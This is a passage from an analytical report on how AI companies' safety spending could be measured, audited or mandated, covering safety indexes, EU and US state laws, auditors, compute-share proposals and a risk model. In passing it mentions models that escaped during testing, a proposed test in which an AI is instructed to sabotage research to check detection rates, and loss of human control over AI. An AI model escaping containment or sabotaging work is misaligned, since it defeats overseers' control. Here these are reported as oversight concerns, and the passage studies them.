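Counting only papers avoids the problem of comparing them with blog posts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12 percent, as safety and reliability research. The 9,439 papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six universities, so the 12 percent does not describe the companies alone. The paper also found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on the stages before a model's release. A company could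 therefore keep the same share of safety papers while publishing less about harm from models in use.

Safety's share of publications is also a poor guide to spending because every item counts equally. Anthropic's 2026 paper on its cheaper classifiers had 29 authors and drew on 1,700 hours of attacks on the final design alone, but it would count the same as a short post by one person. Security and monitoring can also cost far more than research and produce almost no papers.

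### Grading public documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than research. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, mostly from policies, model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

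The staff organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about. They graded against fixed standards, not against the other companies, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

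Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed.

According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic did so in its February 2026 rewrite. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions, and that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments made in earlier versions of its framework.

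Google DeepMind also said in the survey that it had fully implemented the latest version of its framework. This is not evidence that the standard stayed the same, because a company can make a policy less demanding and then fully implement it.

None of the 37 indicators is a staff count or a budget, although the survey has a section on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Reviewers still raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly for having dedicated safety teams, and the index urges xAI to "build a substantial safety team." The institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

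OpenAI volunteered a few sums in its survey response: $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health, and a $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit foundation to health and "AI resilience", with at least $1 billion due within a year. OpenAI didn't say how the $25 billion would be divided, so it's unclear how much would go to safety. The foundation's commitment also doesn't show what the company spends on its own models.

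The index can show whether a company ran a particular kind of test. In July 2026 it found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it assessed. These controlled experiments test whether AI makes people more able to cause harm, and they are expensive because they need human participants. If one edition recorded such a trial and the next reported that the company had stopped running them, that would be good evidence of a cut in testing.

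Small changes in the overall grades mean much less. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and one line of the index still lists it as a C+. If five reviewers graded every area, a single reviewer could cause a 0.02 drop by marking OpenAI one step lower in two of the six areas. The panel had also gained a member since the previous edition, and the institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, so OpenAI's grade could have fallen without any change in its conduct.

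Missing information can also lower a grade. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and it has to assume that official reports are true. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey, and completing the survey is itself one of the indicators. xAI would probably have scored badly anyway, since reviewers also criticised its thin testing and the sexualised images that Grok produced, but the missing response makes the size of the fall hard to interpret.

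Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* raises the separate concern that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and chose several reviewers who share its worries, including the AI professors Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need.

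The objection about the institute's views has some merit. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company that spends heavily on safety but opposes such a ban would get no credit on that indicator. A less worried panel would probably have given generally higher grades. But the reviewers' strictness doesn't explain changes in the text of a framework, and anyone can confirm that the pause commitments were weakened by comparing the old and new versions. The index is more reliable on those changes than on whether a company deserves a C or a B.

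### Conflicting evidence about OpenAI

Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had dropped from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. The figure of 200 safety staff reported in 2026 almost certainly covers different jobs, so comparing it with his 16 doesn't show whether the company's safety staff grew. Meanwhile, safety's share of OpenAI's blog posts was rising, and the company's grade in the index slipped.

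| Evidence | Result for OpenAI | What it would take to show a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Staff numbers | 16 people in 2024, about 200 in 2026, probably in different jobs | Fewer people in the same jobs on two dates |
| Publications | Safety's share of blog posts rose | A lower share and fewer safety papers, with no change in what the company chooses to publish |
| Graded documents | C+ to C, and weaker commitments on pausing | A weaker promise, or a test that the company no longer runs |

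Only the public documents support a claim of decline at OpenAI, and they show a decline in what the company promises to do. A company can weaken its promises while spending more. In 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 people to safety work, nine months after a rewrite that weakened its promises.

If all three kinds of evidence showed a decline at a company, the case would be stronger, but less so than it might seem, because a single event can affect all three. When a research team leaves, staff numbers fall at once and publications fall some months later. The index would probably reflect the same loss, because published safety research is one of its indicators.

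## What regulators, auditors and minimum-spending rules could verify

Someone with legal powers or access to internal records could answer many questions that outsiders can't settle from job titles and blog posts. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another party's actions. For frontier AI, that could mean confirming that a developer ran specified safety tests, or measuring its computing resources. Confirming how much compute went to safety is harder, because somebody first has to decide which work counts as safety.

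### Laws on frontier developers

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties. They must evaluate the models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

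The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is probably the closest any current AI rule comes to a safety budget. Each signatory promises that its management will oversee the resources given to the people responsible for large-scale risks. These resources include staff, money, compute and access to information, and the amounts must be "appropriate" to the risks. Signatories also promise their testers enough compute and time, and the code suggests that at least 20 business days is reasonable for most evaluations. Some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had less than a week in early 2025, before the code existed.

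The code sets no minimum sum or percentage. A company could halve its safety staff and argue that the rest was appropriate, much as Anthropic's responsible officer can decide what counts as "sufficient". A regulator would probably need evidence of consequences, such as skipped tests, to prove a breach.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand the technical documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If that information is not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can impose them for misleading answers too.

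The Commission could plausibly ask a signatory how many people and how much compute its risk teams have, because the code makes resources part of compliance. With Meta, it would have to base the question on the Act's general duties. No such request is publicly known, and the answers might stay confidential because the Commission must protect trade secrets. Australia's regulator went further with its notice to X by publishing staff numbers from before and after the cuts.

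California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The framework must cover how the company manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", as quoted from the law in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). That requirement covers incidents like OpenAI's, in which the models escaped during testing.

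SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, without retaliation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An accountant who noticed that safety compute had halved might not have this protection, although California's general whistleblower law could still apply.

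New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and prohibits false statements. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. The Act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

Neither state law requires a company to spend a particular amount on safety or publish what it spends. If a developer announced that 5 percent of its compute went to preventing catastrophes when the true figure was 2 percent, it could face a penalty under SB 53. A developer that announced nothing could cut the share from 5 percent to 2 percent without making a false statement. The penalty is also small compared with the possible saving, since 3 percent of Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was about $167 million.

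Liability gives companies a reason to leave numbers out of their frameworks, as it does with share prospectuses. A company that published a staffing range and then fell below it could be breaking the law.

Many provisions of both state laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggests setting the threshold by a company's annual spending on AI research or compute instead. This wouldn't require any spending on safety, but regulators would have to obtain a reliable figure for total research spending or compute, which they could then use to calculate the share that goes to safety.

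Anthropic supported these state laws but argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough. Amodei wants mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and an agency that can block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such an agency would judge the model, so a company could pass with a small safety budget or fail with a large one.

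### Auditors and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Internal teams will check that the controls work, independent auditors will assess them and a board committee will oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

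Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The six companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The audits may make that description less accurate, depending on who chooses the auditors and whether they can publish bad results.

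An audit of controls can find failures that no budget figure would show. For example, an auditor who sent test requests through every route into Claude could have found within a day that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running on its human feedback platforms. But the same audit could miss a deep cut in long-term research, because the existing controls would keep working.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company for long periods, with access close to an employee's. They could learn about decisions that don't appear in published reports. An evaluator at OpenAI in 2023, for example, could have recorded how much compute the Superalignment team received under the 20 percent pledge, and when.

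Outside reviewers have already shown how useful access to a company's reasoning can be. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had based a judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A reader who saw only the conclusion could have assumed the evidence was much stronger.

Auditors who have access to a company's systems still face problems. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that auditing AI systems in real time will be extremely difficult when a company runs thousands of partly autonomous agents. It is also becoming harder to see how models reach their answers. Some critics distrust the evaluators because of their close ties to the industry, including shared investors and funders. An evaluator who depends on a company for future work may hesitate to criticise it.

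Auditors could use sampling to check the share of compute that a company says it spends on safety. Suppose a company says that 20 percent of its research compute goes to safety. An auditor could pick 400 chip-hours at random from its records, look up the job each chip was running, and classify the jobs without seeing the company's labels. If the claim were true, the auditor's estimate would usually fall between 16 and 24 percent. An estimate of 10 percent would be strong evidence of mislabelling or of a disagreement about what counts as safety. Such a disagreement could easily change the estimate by more than the sampling error, so the auditor and the company would have to agree on written definitions first.

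The company could still hide a cut if it controlled which records the auditor saw. Total compute is easier to check independently, because power use and chip purchases limit how much a company can have. Gan also cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. They can't easily tell whether the training is for safety.

### Numbers that companies could report

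Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their own research and how this affects human oversight. Several would also help outsiders track safety spending.

For staff numbers, the company would report how many researchers it has on each team and how senior they are. Personnel departments already hold most of this information. For compute, it would report how much goes to each stage of training, to experiments and evaluations, to its own use of AI, and to customers. Chan and colleagues expect companies to track this closely for planning but consider the information highly sensitive because rivals could learn from it. The proposed categories divide compute by stage of work, so safety research could fall into almost any of them. Even perfect figures would not show safety's share of compute unless the company labelled it separately.

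Software would measure how researchers spend their time by classifying what is on their screens, for example as writing code or reviewing AI-produced work. This would show whether people were still checking AI's work as the amount of it grew. It would miss thinking done away from the screen, and employees might object to the surveillance.

| Measure | What it would show | How relabelling could defeat it | A way to check |
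|---|---|---|---|
| Staff by team | Whether a safety team shrank | Moving product engineers into a "safety" department | Compare the same people's tasks on two dates |
| Compute by use | How much goes to evaluations or to customers | Recording ordinary performance tests as safety evaluations | Have outsiders classify a random sample of jobs |
| Researchers' time | How long people spend checking AI's work | Recording routine debugging as oversight | Plant known errors and count how many reviewers find |

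A company that uses AI for its safety research could report fewer people while spending more. For example, a safety department might have 100 researchers at $1 million each and $100 million of compute, then two years later have 60 researchers at the same cost and $240 million of compute. Headcount would fall by 40 percent, but spending would rise from $200 million to $300 million. Chan and colleagues' "capital share", the share of research spending that goes to compute, would help explain the change, as it would rise from 50 to 80 percent. They propose it for research as a whole, though, so a company would have to calculate it separately for safety.

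The department would still have 40 fewer people to notice problems and question decisions. Whether that matters depends on how well the AI does the work, which none of these figures measure. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest measuring results more directly. For example, a company could instruct an AI to sabotage research and record how often the company's oversight system catches the attempts. The company could not raise this detection rate by renaming a team, but it could by choosing easier attempts.

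Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies would collect most of these numbers themselves and might understate how much they had automated, for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations confirm the results or run the surveys. They also recommend that governments create confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Publishing only totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a cut at one company. If five developers each had 100 safety researchers, and one cut 50 while the other four each added 15, the industry total would rise from 500 to 510.

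### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in the journal *Science* that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 would have been about $3.2 billion. That is 8 to 12 times the $270 million to $390 million of safety compute estimated from the company's one-week figure. The real gap would be smaller, because the estimate leaves out salaries and the proposal covers ethical use as well as safety.

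*How to pace the US frontier* proposes minimum shares of compute rather than of spending. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A company would have to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The proposal mainly aims to slow work on capabilities, and the safety minimum also gives companies a use for some of the compute they could no longer use for that work.

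Meeting these numbers would require a very large change in spending. In early 2026, at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers, and perhaps 3 to 4 percent went to safety.

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects will probably be a mixture of both. It proposes making companies publish the results and code from all compute that counts towards the safety minimum, with limited exceptions such as details of a model's design. If a company secretly used this compute to improve its products, it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the benefits for free. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

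Publication could make the safety work less relevant, because researchers might avoid testing their company's newest methods for fear of revealing them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the system produced useful safety research, then raise the minimum. Companies could also donate compute to independent safety nonprofits. These donations would be easier to verify because the recipient could confirm the amount.

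Even genuine safety research can improve a model's capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that the 25 percent of compute spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on them directly. Under that assumption, the company's effective capability effort would be twice the 5 percent that the rule appeared to allow.

A company could get around the customer minimum by selling computing to an outside firm, having that firm generate training data and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. It would give auditors extensive access to enforce these bans, though it thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

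### The September 2026 statements

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. On 12 September, the heads of the companies publicly took a similar position within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and Musk replied that "Dario is right." Altman also agreed, and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

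As Berkowitz reports them, none of the four statements committed a company to a share of compute, a number of safety staff or a date. The companies also had not agreed on what "slow" or "embedded third-party evaluators" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the announcement was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

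Anthropic did delay training its next model in November, which partly answers Sacks. But Amodei had also argued that if US companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. A company that accepts this reasoning could abandon a promised delay whenever its estimate of the lead shrank, and outsiders would find that estimate hard to check.

Slowing development also does not guarantee more spending on safety. A company could delay a training run and rent the chips to customers. To judge whether a delay improved safety, an auditor would need to know what resources the safety teams received during that time and how they used them.

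### Gan's model of extra safety compute

Gan tries to calculate how much a larger share of compute for safety research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, and who should give up that compute. Catastrophe here means that humans permanently lose control of AI. The model starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything.

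Some of the danger builds up with every month that a powerful model is in use, and some comes from each step to a stronger one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Gan writes the risk at any moment as:

risk per month = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of spending time at the current level of capability, k is the danger of advancing, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. H is the risk summed over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for advancing at full speed.

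Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when the company studies its models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Raising that share from 5 to 14.8 percent therefore nearly triples safety compute but speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

Gan then limits customers' losses, in the main case to 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Under this limit, customers' share of compute can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent. If the company keeps the new shares constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent.

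Making the same sacrifice early works better still. In the best plan of this kind that Gan found, the company begins with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the initial probability is lower. The two results are not fully independent, because the plan removes about half of the total risk, H, in both cases.

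The compute could instead come from capability research. Moving one percentage point from capability research to safety delays the final model by about 0.11 months. In the main case, the delay gives more time to learn, so the move reduces total risk by 25 percent more than taking the same compute from customers. But customers also have to wait longer for the chips that become free when capability research ends.

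The answer therefore depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If they could use all of them, taking resources for safety work from customers reduces risk by 0.084 per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 when the resources come from capability research. Taking them from customers therefore sacrifices less service for the same reduction in risk. If customers could use none of the extra chips, they lose less by waiting, so the figure for capability research rises to 0.111 and capability research should contribute too.

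Once research takes more than 64 percent of compute, slowing capability research is the cheaper source in either case. Gan argues that Anthropic had passed this point by 2026, but his 73 percent figure includes more than research, so the actual research share could be below 64 percent.

These results rest on judgements, not measurements. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. The project also guessed that a strict safety regime could reduce the figure to around 40 percent. Gan treats that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works, so the model can't show that it does. In the main case, Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the most capable model is finished. In one variant where the danger continues,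 a similar plan with constant shares leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99 percent.

Gan also assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the split, which no regulator can do today. He compared fixed rules with what a better-informed regulator would choose, and the results suggest that classifying research correctly would be valuable. Knowing in advance whether safety work also improved capabilities removed the largest error in his tests, 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe probability. Knowing whether safety research was unusually unproductive did not reduce the probability of catastrophe.

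### Whether spending floors reward labels

The main objection to a minimum share is that a company can meet it by relabeling existing work as safety research. If Gan's starting company had to spend 15 percent of its compute on safety, it could reclassify 10 percentage points of capability research, such as training models to follow instructions, and report full compliance without changing how it uses its compute. It could also move compute into safety research but choose projects that were useless or mainly helped its products.

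A minimum-spending rule can also penalise efficiency. If the rule sets a minimum share for safety, switching to filters that need less compute, like Anthropic's, would bring a company closer to breaching it, so the company would have some reason to keep its old filters. But a company that did switch would have to put the saved compute into other safety work.

Supporters of minimum-spending rules can reply that regulators often can't see results until harm occurs. A standard based on outcomes would, for a rare catastrophe, depend on an estimate of its probability. That estimate could be as easy to manipulate as a budget label, because companies would press the assessors to report a low number.

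The case for minimum-spending rules is much weaker where results can be tested in advance. Regulators can attack a filter, or plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, so they have little need to specify how much compute a company uses on filtering or review. The case is stronger for exploratory research, because nobody knows beforehand which project will succeed. Even there, meeting the minimum shows only that a company made an effort, and only if auditors can stop it from relabelling other work as safety research.

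The AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk to a compute floor. The limit could be, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with several outside assessors estimating each company's risk. A company could then meet the limit by choosing a safer design, whatever it cost. But the AI Futures Project warns that this depends on competent assessors who can resist pressure, and that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor is cruder but would apply to every company in the same way.

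Under Trout's proposal for compulsory insurance, insurers would check AI companies' safety practices and lose money if those checks failed. Insurers can monitor a company, charge more for worse practices and refuse cover. They can also fund safety research that benefits all their customers. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other industries have sometimes encouraged box-ticking or underpriced cover to win business, so he favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI companies it covers. That insurer would still get little direct feedback on rare catastrophes, because it could collect premiums for many years before a claim revealed that its checks were too weak.
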